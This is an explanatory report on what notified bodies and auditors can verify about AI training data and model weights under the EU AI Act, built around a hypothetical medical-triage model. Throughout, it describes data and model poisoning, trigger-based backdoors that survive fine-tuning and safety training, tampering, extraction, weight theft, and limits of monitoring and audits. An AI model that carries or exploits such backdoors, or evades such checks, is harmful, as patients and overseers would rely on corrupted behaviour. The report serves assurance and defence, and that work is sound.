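# What third-party conformity assessment can verify about AI training data and model integrity

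## What is being certified, and what can go wrong with it

Conformity assessment establishes whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. European law has long required it for machinery, radio equipment, protective gear and medical devices, and the EU AI Act extends the requirement to high-risk AI systems. In third-party conformity assessment, an independent body, the assessor, does the checking. An assessor of an AI system has to deal with two things that machinery inspectors never did: the training data from which the model acquired its behaviour, and the weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Someone may have corrupted the data, or may later copy, alter or replace the weights. How much of this an outside body can establish, and how firmly, is disputed.

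In a hypothetical case, a provider (the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) seeks a certificate for a medical-triage model. An emergency department nurse types a note about each arriving patient, and the software returns an urgency category. The provider built the model by fine-tuning a language model that another company had pre-trained on a vast amount of internet text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a much smaller dataset, in this case old hospital triage notes, each with the category that a clinician chose. In the EU this provider would most likely need a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated to certify products under EU law. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment from the European standards organisations, puts most medical devices that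 contain software in the risk classes that require a notified body.

### The assessor's vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) gives the standard definitions. In testing, an assessor follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of an object, such as the share of true emergencies that the triage model places in the top category. In inspection, an assessor examines an object and decides whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, to general ones. A clinician who reads a sample of the fine-tuning records to look for wrong categories is inspecting them. Certification is a third party's statement that an object fulfils the requirements. Accreditation is a third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in the particular kind of assessment it offers.

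ISO/IEC require a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no interest as a user. A hospital that tests the model before buying it is therefore a second party. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls counts as the provider, even if the consultant works under a separate company name.

The ISO/IEC standard lists products, processes, services, data, designs, claims, persons and organisations as possible objects of conformity assessment, so a certificate "for the triage model" might cover the weights, the fine-tuning records, or only the management system of the company that made them. A hospital has to read the stated scope to know which. The standard also distinguishes verification, which concerns events that have already happened (the provider did remove duplicate patients before training), from validation, which concerns plausibility for a future use (the model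 will suit a hospital that supplied none of the records). Repeated checks, called surveillance, keep a certificate valid, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. Even a valid certificate does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note to the definitions. The word "attestation" can confuse newcomers because ISO/IEC use it for the issuing of the statement of conformity, while computer engineers use it for a signed statement by hardware or software about what it ran.

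### From the collected data to the copy in use

Six steps lie between the raw material and the category on the nurse's screen, and several organisations usually share them.

The supplier of the language model gathers web text, and the provider later gathers hospital records. An assessor can examine both datasets and their provenance, the record of where the data came from and what was done to them. The main threat at this step is data poisoning, the manipulation of training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Different people are able to poison each dataset. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to the most advanced US models, observe that an outsider can plant text on the public web without any access to the company, but cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Data for the later stages of training come mostly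 from private sources, so the attacker usually has to be an insider, who can study the filters first. For the triage model, the insiders include hospital staff who can edit old records and whom the provider has never met.

Web data can also change after inspection. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change the content (NIST, 2025). Inspecting the pages on one day then proves little about what the supplier downloaded a year later. The remedy is for the publisher to supply a hash of each file (a short value, computed from the file, that changes if the file does) and for the supplier to check each download against it.

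Filtering removes duplicates, junk and suspect material. The assessor has the filter's rules and code, a log of what it removed, and the remaining dataset. All of these can be in order while the remaining data still contains poisoned examples, because a careful attacker writes examples that look ordinary. NIST says that filters may remove some poisoned samples, but that finding them in a large body of training data may be very difficult.

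In training, the provider trains the supplier's language model on the filtered records. The objects at this stage are the supplier's file of weights, the training code and settings, the logs, and the intermediate snapshots saved during training. The supplier's file is the route for model poisoning, which is the manipulation of a pre-trained component later built into a new model. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the manipulation. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted through a downstream user's fine-tuning and, in other work, through additional safety training. Whoever controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, which matters most where a provider has outsourced the training run to a firm with more computing power.

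In evaluation, the provider measures the finished model on test records that it kept out of training. An assessor can examine those records, the exact weights file tested, and the results. But an attacker can spoil the evaluation without interfering at this step. If someone altered categories in the hospital archive before the provider split it into training and test records, the test records contain the same alterations, and the poisoned model scores well because it is graded against the altered categories. An assessor can avoid this problem by using test cases from a hospital outside the archive.

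At release, the provider packages the weights with a configuration. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems that is still open to comment and change, defines the configuration to include system prompts, execution settings and anything similar that influences the model's behaviour. The assessor can examine the package and record its hash. The risk after the assessment is tampering, an unauthorised change to the weights or configuration. For example, changing one line of the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every nurse's note, could move borderline chest pains down a category without changing the weights. Tampering also includes replacing the whole model. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an adversary could train a poisoned model separately and swap it in. The stored package is also the natural target of weight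 theft, the copying of the weights from the provider's systems.

The last object is the copy that runs on a hospital's server or in the provider's cloud. An assessor can send it queries and, with the provider's co-operation, compare it with the assessed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, includes that comparison at the second of its four levels of assurance. Tampering and theft remain possible at this step. Anyone with an account can also attempt model extraction, which means reproducing all or part of a model from its answers to queries.

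### What each attack takes, and what it damages

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker wants | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some of the training examples, or their labels | A model that misjudges chosen cases, or every case that contains a trigger | Integrity: someone altered the data and, through them, the model |
| Model poisoning | A pre-trained component, before the provider builds it in | The same, in every product built on the component | Integrity: someone altered the component |
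| Tampering | The stored or running weights or configuration, after the assessment | Different behaviour under a valid certificate | Integrity: someone altered the assessed model |
| Model extraction | An account that can send queries and read answers | A working imitation, or knowledge that helps with other attacks | Confidentiality: someone copied the model's behaviour or part of its content |
| Weight theft | Access to the provider's storage or servers, often through an insider | The exact model | Confidentiality: someone copied the weights |

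According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the input at the time of use, since somebody must supply the trigger. Targeted poisoning, which aims at particular cases, needs only the training data. In the triage case, the trigger has to get into a nurse's note, perhaps through a referring clinic's letter template or a patient's own account of the symptoms. This requirement is useful to an assessor, because a provider that knows who can write text into the notes can partly identify who could set off a backdoor.

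Poisoning can make a model worse overall or plant a specific malicious behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne call the first sabotage and the second subversion, and they expect performance monitoring and ordinary benchmarks to catch sabotage fairly easily. For example, a triage model that misranks every patient would fail its evaluation, but one that underrates only the patients of a certain clinic could pass.

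The word "integrity" has two definitions in this literature, and they come apart on hospital data. CEN-CENELEC take over a general definition from information security, the "property of accuracy and completeness". Banerjee and Aarne mean freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. Records full of honest coding mistakes lack integrity in the CEN-CENELEC sense and have it in the other. The patient suffers either way, but the assessor's task changes. Honest mistakes turn up in a random sample at roughly the rate at which they occur in the archive, whereas an attacker may need only a few altered records and will choose ones that look right. (Readers who go to NIST for attacks on confidentiality will find them under "privacy", the customary label in research on attacks of this kind.)

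Extraction and theft do not change how the triage model works, but they can lead to an integrity problem later. NIST describes model extraction as often a step towards other attacks, because someone who knows a model's weights and architecture can mount stronger attacks than someone who can only query it. The AI-specific documents also leave a gap around weight theft. CEN-CENELEC place model extraction among "confidentiality attacks", which exploit a system's observable outputs and interfaces, and leave the conventional security of servers and networks to other standards. NIST draws much the same line. An assessor who used only these documents might check the limits on queries but not who can read the storage that holds the weights.

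Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely to attack a model's integrity, with insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They leave out criminals who want money, reasoning that stealing weights or holding data to ransom pays better. Their ranking is for the largest US models, and a triage provider probably has more to fear from a disgruntled records clerk than from a foreign intelligence service. But a state that had poisoned the underlying language model would also affect the triage product, even without knowing the product existed.

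An attack's effect on a certificate depends on when the attack happens. Poisoning happens before the assessment, so the assessor examines, and may certify, something that is already defective. If someone tampers with the model after certification, the assessment may have been faultless, but the hospital is running a different model. Extraction or theft leaves the certified copy intact but creates another copy that nobody assesses. A well-meant update by the provider breaks the link between certificate and model just as tampering does.

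### Three claims an assessor might sign

An assessor could make three kinds of claim in the certificate for the triage model. The first is that the provider followed a procedure, such as its written procedure for filtering the hospital records. The second is that the model has a measured property, such as making no dangerous error on 3,000 test cases. The third is that the model contains nothing hidden, such as planted behaviour.

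Assessors check a claim about procedure against documents, logs and interviews. They have good reason to rely on such claims for software, because nobody can test it exhaustively. According to the 2024 technical report, this is why notified bodies under the EU's former medical-device directives expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment. A sound process makes the provider's own mistakes rarer, but it offers less protection against poisoning, which is a deliberate act by someone else. The triage provider could truthfully claim to have carried out every step of its filtering procedure and still have trained on records that a hospital employee altered.

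A claim about a measured property rests on a measurement that another assessor could repeat. Some of these measurements are exact, such as checking whether two files have the same hash. *AIBoMGen* (2026) and *TAIBOM* (2025), two proposals for signed inventories of the parts of an AI system, both use hashes. With *AIBoMGen*, a signed record links the dataset, the training job and the resulting model, and a verifier recomputes the hashes to see whether any file has changed. *TAIBOM* contrasts signed, hash-verified datasets with model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models and have no signature or integrity check. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the original hash. *TAIBOM* lists hash checks as a means of detecting data poisoning, but they can detect only poisoning that happens after that point.

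Performance figures are also measurements, but statistical ones. If an assessor draws *n* cases at random from the patients of several hospitals, and the model's true rate of dangerous errors is *p*, the probability of seeing no such errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So if the model makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 cases, the assessor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. This applies to patients like those in the sample, but not to notes that someone has written to make the model fail.

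That limit makes it much harder to show that nothing is hidden, because an attacker picks a trigger that ordinary notes will not contain. Banerjee and Aarne mention random strings as possible triggers, and there are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters alone. Three thousand clean test cases, or even three million, are therefore almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor. An assessor with white-box access, who can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, has more evidence than one with black-box access, who can only query the model. But *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the security of AI coding tools, points out that nobody can check weights entry by entry, and that backdoors are hard to find and even harder to remove. NIST adds that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that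 some cryptography has, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. CEN-CENELEC disclaim any guarantee against all possible attacks. A hospital manager may well take "certified" to mean that nothing is hidden, when the certificate is based on the assessor's reading of the filtering logs.

There are four views on what an assessor can responsibly sign. Some people think the assessor should certify the provider's procedures and records. Others think auditors need deep and continuing access, as in *Frontier AI Auditing*, or that cryptographic evidence should replace the provider's assurances, as in *AIBoMGen*. The fourth view is that no assessment can certify that nothing is hidden. People who hold these views disagree about whether inspecting a dataset can find poisoned data, whether testing a finished model can find a planted behaviour, whether anyone can confirm that the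 model in use is the one the assessor examined, and what an assessor can check about extraction and theft.

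## The first view: certify the provider's procedures and records

EU legislators, standards bodies and notified bodies broadly agree that an assessor should certify how well a provider controls its data and model, judging mainly from the provider's records. The approach comes from product safety. An inspector cannot test every pressure vessel until it bursts, so the maker documents the steel, the welds and the welders' qualifications, and the inspector checks the documents and tests a sample. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the AI Act's approach to a 2008 EU framework of eight standard procedures, or modules, which divide the work differently between manufacturer and assessor. The AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies largely mirrors a variant called H1, in which the assessor approves the manufacturer's quality system and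 also examines the product's design.

There is a good argument for extending this to AI. By the time an assessor arrives, the triage provider has chosen which hospital records to keep and finished training, and tests on the finished model reveal little about either step. A log of what the filter removed, or a contract stating who may edit the hospital archive, is often the only evidence of how the provider handled the data. A provider with a working procedure for checking new records will also probably use it on next year's batch, which no test of this year's model can show.

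Supporters of this view also claim less for a certificate than critics of the view sometimes suppose. The AI Act requires cybersecurity measures that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". An assessor who certifies under this standard attests that the provider took suitable measures against poisoning. A poisoned model could therefore be certified even if the provider and the assessor followed every rule.

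### What the Act requires of data and security

Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that learn from data to manage their training, validation and testing datasets in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes considering where the data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned them. The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. An assessor of the triage model could ask whether the archive contains enough children, or whether the clinicians who chose the categories followed the same guidelines.

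These questions concern ordinary defects, and Article 10 does not mention attackers. A deliberately altered record is also an error, so the article covers it in principle, but an assessor checking for gaps and bias has no particular reason to look for sabotage.

The fifth paragraph of *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. These attacks include data and model poisoning, breaches of confidentiality and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err). The triage provider might limit who can edit the archive (prevention) and compare its copy with the hospitals' originals (detection). If it found altered records, it might suspend the model, then remove the records and retrain. Letting nurses override the category would limit the damage in the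 meantime.

The paragraph concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties". That term fits an outsider who plants text on the web, and probably a hospital clerk who is allowed to edit records but not to change a model's behaviour. It fits an engineer on the provider's staff less well. A provider that plants a behaviour in its own product is not a third party, so an assessor who checks only for compliance with this paragraph has little reason to look for that.

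Since July 2026, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The triage provider cannot use this alternative because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

### Which systems need a notified body

The Act classes a system as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists older product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. Article 43 sets the conformity assessment procedure. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the text as adopted in 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on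 AI, has since replaced the paragraph on products and postponed the dates.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), harmonised standards or common specifications applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body, under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
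| Other Annex III uses (points 2 to 8) | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

Notified bodies therefore never assess most kinds of system in Annex III. A company that sells software to rank job applicants assesses its own data governance and defences against poisoning. The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to these systems, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

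The triage model is on both lists. Annex III, point 5, includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and under that point alone the provider would assess its own model. But the model is also a medical device of a kind that most likely needs a notified body. The Omnibus gives the product law precedence, so the notified body requirement would still apply. The Omnibus has no equivalent rule for choosing between the two dates, so a cautious provider would prepare for the earlier one.

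Harmonised standards can reduce the number of outside checks. A biometrics provider that applies them in full may assess itself. Some product laws likewise let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI component, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. These rules are consistent with a belief that a good written procedure, properly followed, deserves trust. As standards for AI appear, some providers will gain the right to do without an assessor.

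The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is responsible for the third-party assessment of some systems, mainly biometric systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission has a notified body carry out the assessment on its behalf, and the provider pays that body.

### An Annex VII assessment, step by step

*Annex VII* sets out what a notified body does. The provider first applies for approval of its quality management system, the written procedures it follows to design, test and maintain its AI systems. The application contains those procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. The provider also declares that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several until one approves. The notified body then decides whether the quality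 management system meets the requirements of Article 17 and gives its reasons.

A second application covers the particular AI system. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, must be given full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, remotely if necessary, but only as far as its task requires. For the triage model, this lets the assessor read the hospital records themselves and not just the provider's description of them.

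The provider may not have all the data, however. It never held the web text on which its supplier trained the language model. The Act requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union kept general-purpose models within this duty even where the supplier releases them under an open licence, and added fines for breaches. But what the supplier must provide depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and it is far from clear that this includes letting a notified body search several trillion words of web text.

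If the documentation leaves doubts, the notified body may demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. For the triage example, that could mean testing the model on cases from a hospital outside the archive.

Access to the model is subject to stricter terms. The notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, it has tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it makes a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

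An assessor worried about a backdoor will have difficulty meeting these conditions, because ordinary tests will not trigger it and the assessor will have nothing specific to put in the request. The assessor could argue that other means are always insufficient for detecting backdoors. The provider could answer that the law requires appropriate measures against poisoning, that its records document those measures, and that looking inside the model is unnecessary. *Annex VII* does not settle the argument. If the provider's reading prevails, white-box access will be rare in European certification, even though the law provides for it.

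At the end of the assessment, the notified body either issues a certificate, which must contain the information needed to identify the system, or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data fail the requirements, the refusal must explain what was wrong with them, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, even if it has corrected its documents. For the triage provider, retraining on a cleaned set of hospital records might take days. If the fault lay in the supplier's web text, the provider would need a different language model, since fine-tuning the same one again might not fix the problem.

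The certificate does not last indefinitely. Article 44 limits it to five years for AI systems covered by Annex I and four for those covered by Annex III, and the notified body can renew it for further periods of the same maximum length after a reassessment. Meanwhile the notified body audits the quality system periodically. It may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run additional tests on systems it has certified. (The provider must also report changes that could affect compliance, which raises the separate question of whether the model in use is still the one that the notified body assessed.)

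A medical device follows the procedure in medical-device law, with only parts of *Annex VII* added. In the 2024 text, those parts were the access to datasets and models, the further tests and the retraining rule. In 2026 the Omnibus added the assessment of the quality system and the periodic audits. This gave the assessor more to check in the provider's organisation but did not change the conditions for access to the model.

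### What notified bodies examine in medical devices today

Medical devices offer the best evidence of how such assessments work, because notified bodies have certified medical software for years. The most widely applicable procedure in the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 combines an audit of the manufacturer's quality system with an examination of technical files. For software, the file describes the development process and summarises the tests the manufacturer ran before release. Notified bodies audit the manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

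How closely a notified body examines a device's file depends on the device's risk class. In the highest class, it examines each device individually. In the middle classes, it examines the files of representative devices and samples others over the life of the certificate. The triage software's class depends on how much harm a wrong triage category could do. If the software fell in a middle class and the provider sold several similar products, the notified body might examine the full file of one of those products first.

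Sampling is defensible if the same quality system produced all the files, since a fault in the system should appear in any of them. It is a weaker defence against poisoning. An attacker who altered one hospital's records would affect the products trained on them, but the file of a sister product trained on other data would look sound.

The 2017 regulation also has no rules on training data. A notified body can ask about the data when it examines the manufacturer's evidence of safety and performance, but only the AI Act gives it a right to inspect the datasets. Existing practice therefore shows that notified bodies can audit a software company's procedures year after year, but provides much less evidence that they can detect signs of attack in a dataset.

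Jacobs and colleagues also have doubts, which are notable because they work within the certification system, at the German Accreditation Body, the public authority that accredits private assessors in Germany. They argue that by borrowing procedures from product laws, the AI Act also borrows a risk classification that takes too little account of dangers specific to AI. They also question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems at all. They do not reject documented control, but their criticism implies that the EU adopted the method before adapting it sufficiently to AI.

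### The standards that fill in the detail

Words such as "appropriate" give the assessor wide discretion, which European standards are supposed to narrow. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces the publication of the first European standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. The standard specifies how a provider should define, run and maintain such a system, and is meant mainly to help providers show that they comply with Article 17. That article requires, among other things, written procedures for acquiring, labelling, filtering and retaining data. CEN-CENELEC expect the standard to give companies legal certainty and a clearer way to demonstrate conformity. But the legal presumption of conformity begins only when the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, and the announcement mentions no citation.

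The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and it follows Article 15(5) closely. A provider describes the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter and selects measures. The draft treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately. It groups the measures against each, and those against confidentiality attacks, under the Act's five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

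Another clause of the draft covers testing, with separate parts on resistance to poisoning and on confidentiality. It also covers which events in a system's life trigger a test, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. This could help a hospital compare certificates from two notified bodies, if both test against the same assumed attacker and apply the same pass mark.

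But the draft leaves the provider considerable freedom. CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that techniques are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than for others. Where a provider cannot reasonably use a given technique, it may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. In difficult cases, the assessor will therefore be judging the quality of a written justification. The draft also disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks. It treats cybersecurity as a level of resilience that a provider can reach and document, and accepts that some risk will remain.

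A standard on dataset quality and governance, prEN 18284, is in preparation for Article 10. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, presented the data requirements as convenor of a working group in the responsible committee. It is unclear how far the draft has advanced since then. The lack of a finished standard is a serious gap for anyone who wants to certify training data, because assessors have no agreed European measure of when a dataset is representative enough or has too many errors.

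Companies that want a certificate now often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and controls, including controls on the quality and provenance of data. Because the certificate is issued to the organisation, the triage company could replace its model a month after certification and keep the certificate, as long as it followed its own procedures for replacing models. *Annex VII*, by contrast, requires both approval of the quality system and an assessment of the technical documentation, and the certificate for the documentation identifies a particular AI system. A hospital that receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a sales pack can use it as evidence of how the company is managed, but can't tell from it whether anyone outside the company has examined the triage model.

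### The timetable, and who is ready to assess

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, with a later date for products. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union attributes their postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and the conformity assessment framework.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling units of the same design without a new assessment under the AI Act until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A triage product sold to a private clinic in early 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without an assessor examining its training data under Article 10, although medical-device law would apply throughout.

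As of October 2026, it is unclear whether any member state has designated a notified body under the AI Act. In the meantime, the Omnibus allows bodies already notified under medical-device law and the other product laws in Annex I, Section A, to assess AI systems against the Act's requirements if an authority has checked them against certain of the Act's rules on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect.

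The Omnibus also introduces a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. One set refers to the product law and another to the technology. A body that wanted to certify the triage model would need the code for medical devices and, because the model is built on a language model, the code for generative AI. The list reflects the fact that competence in one kind of AI does not carry over to another. A body that knows how to assess software for reading X-rays may have no staff who can judge how a supplier filtered web text.

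### The charge that this certifies paperwork

Critics object that all of this certifies only paperwork. The assessor reads documents that the provider wrote, and those can all be in order even if the training data contain altered records. Small companies' documents may also lack detail, because the Omnibus lets small and medium-sized providers submit technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The triage provider may well be small enough to qualify.

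Defenders of the approach reply that records matter most after something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital notices, a year after certification, that the model gives low priority to patients from one referring clinic. If the provider kept a record of which hospital supplied each training example, and a copy of the archive from the day of training, an investigator can compare that copy with each hospital's own files and find the altered categories. The access log may identify who altered them. The same records show which other products used the archive, so their providers can check them too. Without the records, the investigator would have no means of finding out why the model behaves oddly.

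Records also expose the provider to liability. Under the AI Act, a provider risks fines for giving authorities or notified bodies false or misleading information, and must keep its technical documentation and the notified body's decisions for ten years after the product goes on sale. Injured patients can also sue under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. A manager who signs a statement that every record passed a check against the hospital's originals knows that a judge may read it, and so has a real incentive to make sure it is true. Relying on that incentive costs far less than examining every model from the inside.

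The reply is persuasive but incomplete, because the investigation in the example depends on the provider having kept the training data. The ten-year rule requires providers to keep documents about the data, but not the data themselves. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order companies to retain data, but only for the systems it supervises, which exclude AI systems related to medical devices and the other products in Annex I. An assessor who takes this view seriously should therefore approve the quality system only if the provider keeps a dated copy of the training data.

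Liability also falls mainly on the provider, who is usually one of the victims in a poisoning case. Liability gives the provider a reason to supervise hospitals and suppliers more closely, and an access log may deter a clerk who knows about it. Neither will do much to deter a foreign intelligence service that planted text on the web under a false name, and liability comes too late for the patients who waited too long before anyone noticed the pattern.

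## The second view: give auditors deep and continuing access

A notified body that works mainly from documentation learns what the provider wrote down, but not whether the staff worked that way. The triage provider's procedure may require a clinician to review every hospital record that the filter flags, and the log may show a tick beside each one. But the clinician may have ticked four hundred of them without opening any. To find that out, an assessor would have to talk to her or check the records for remaining errors.

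People who hold the second view want assessors, whom they usually call auditors, to have that kind of access routinely. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, sets out the fullest version of this view, though only Brundage is committed to every claim in it. Auditors would see models, training data, logs and records of decisions, interview staff, and keep monitoring after release. Annex VII of the AI Act gives a notified body access to the model only when other means have failed. Brundage and his co-authors would start with closer access than that and deepen it as the stakes rise.

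They worry most that an audit can be right about the thing examined and wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error. The triage provider might submit its main product and leave out a version it fine-tuned for one hospital group. Or the model might rank patients well, but other software might cut off long notes before the line about chest pain reaches it. An auditor can also learn little from a well-protected public interface about who can open the folder of training records. An auditor who may look only at the submitted model will miss all of these problems.

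The argument for continuing access is that an AI system's settings and behaviour can change within hours, so automated monitoring would track them. Governance changes slowly, and a thorough review of it once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse when one of them no longer held. A notified body's certificate, by contrast, stays valid for years unless the body suspends or withdraws it.

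### Why testing from outside is not enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had already made the technical argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside auditors of the best-known commercial models could do little more than send queries and read answers. The faults they find this way depend on which queries they think to send, and Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that such testing does not reliably find. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

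An auditor with white-box access can use the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase a chosen output. An auditor looking for notes that push a heart-attack patient into the lowest category can follow the gradient step by step instead of trying notes at random. This is harder with text because words can't be changed by small amounts. The auditor can instead alter the model's internal activity directly, which researchers call a latent space attack. If no small alteration of that activity makes the model misrank the patient, an undiscovered note is less likely to do so. Casper and colleagues recommend the method for backdoors in particular, but their cited evidence that it predicts resistance to hostile inputs comes from image models.

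An auditor with white-box access can also study what information a model encodes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could apply the same test to a triage model suspected of underrating one clinic's patients. If a classifier could not identify the clinic from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than results from a set of sample notes. Identifying the clinic would prove little, since a model can encode a clinic's name without using it to rate patients.

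Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. With the training data, an auditor can investigate poisoning and trace a fault to its origin. They point to researchers who searched widely used public datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. This is good evidence for opening datasets to outsiders, but weaker evidence that outsiders would find poisoned data, because an altered triage category can't be recognised on sight as such content can.

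*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends testing from outside. It presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and identifies several advantages: the method works on any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets, and measures the behaviour that users will encounter. A hospital, for example, cares about the category that appears on the nurse's screen. This position is close to that of Casper and colleagues, who also want black-box tests and reserve deeper access for audits that need more scrutiny. The two papers disagree mainly about how often audits will need it.

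Later work examines levels of access between the extremes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the gains from grey-box access, which gives an evaluator some internal information but not the whole model. This information can include log-probabilities, which show how much weight the model gives each possible answer. Without them, a triage model that chooses the right category by 51 to 49 looks as reliable as one that chooses it by 99 to 1. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that an auditor needs enough queries and computing power. In their simulated audits, these could make up for limited access in some tasks but not in others.

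### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and his co-authors sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access to model and training data | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor cannot detect | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with log-probabilities; the company's statements about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Practice that departs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible in January 2026 |
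| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; part of the training data; samples of training and test logs | Carelessness; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; the training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion or compromised monitoring; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
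| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployed settings, with tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At the two lower levels, an auditor looks for honest error and carelessness, and can rule out only some of either. The two higher levels account for the possibility that the company is lying. At AAL-3 an auditor should catch most concealment, but only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception, with the confidence that rival states want from an arms-control treaty. The authors recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies.

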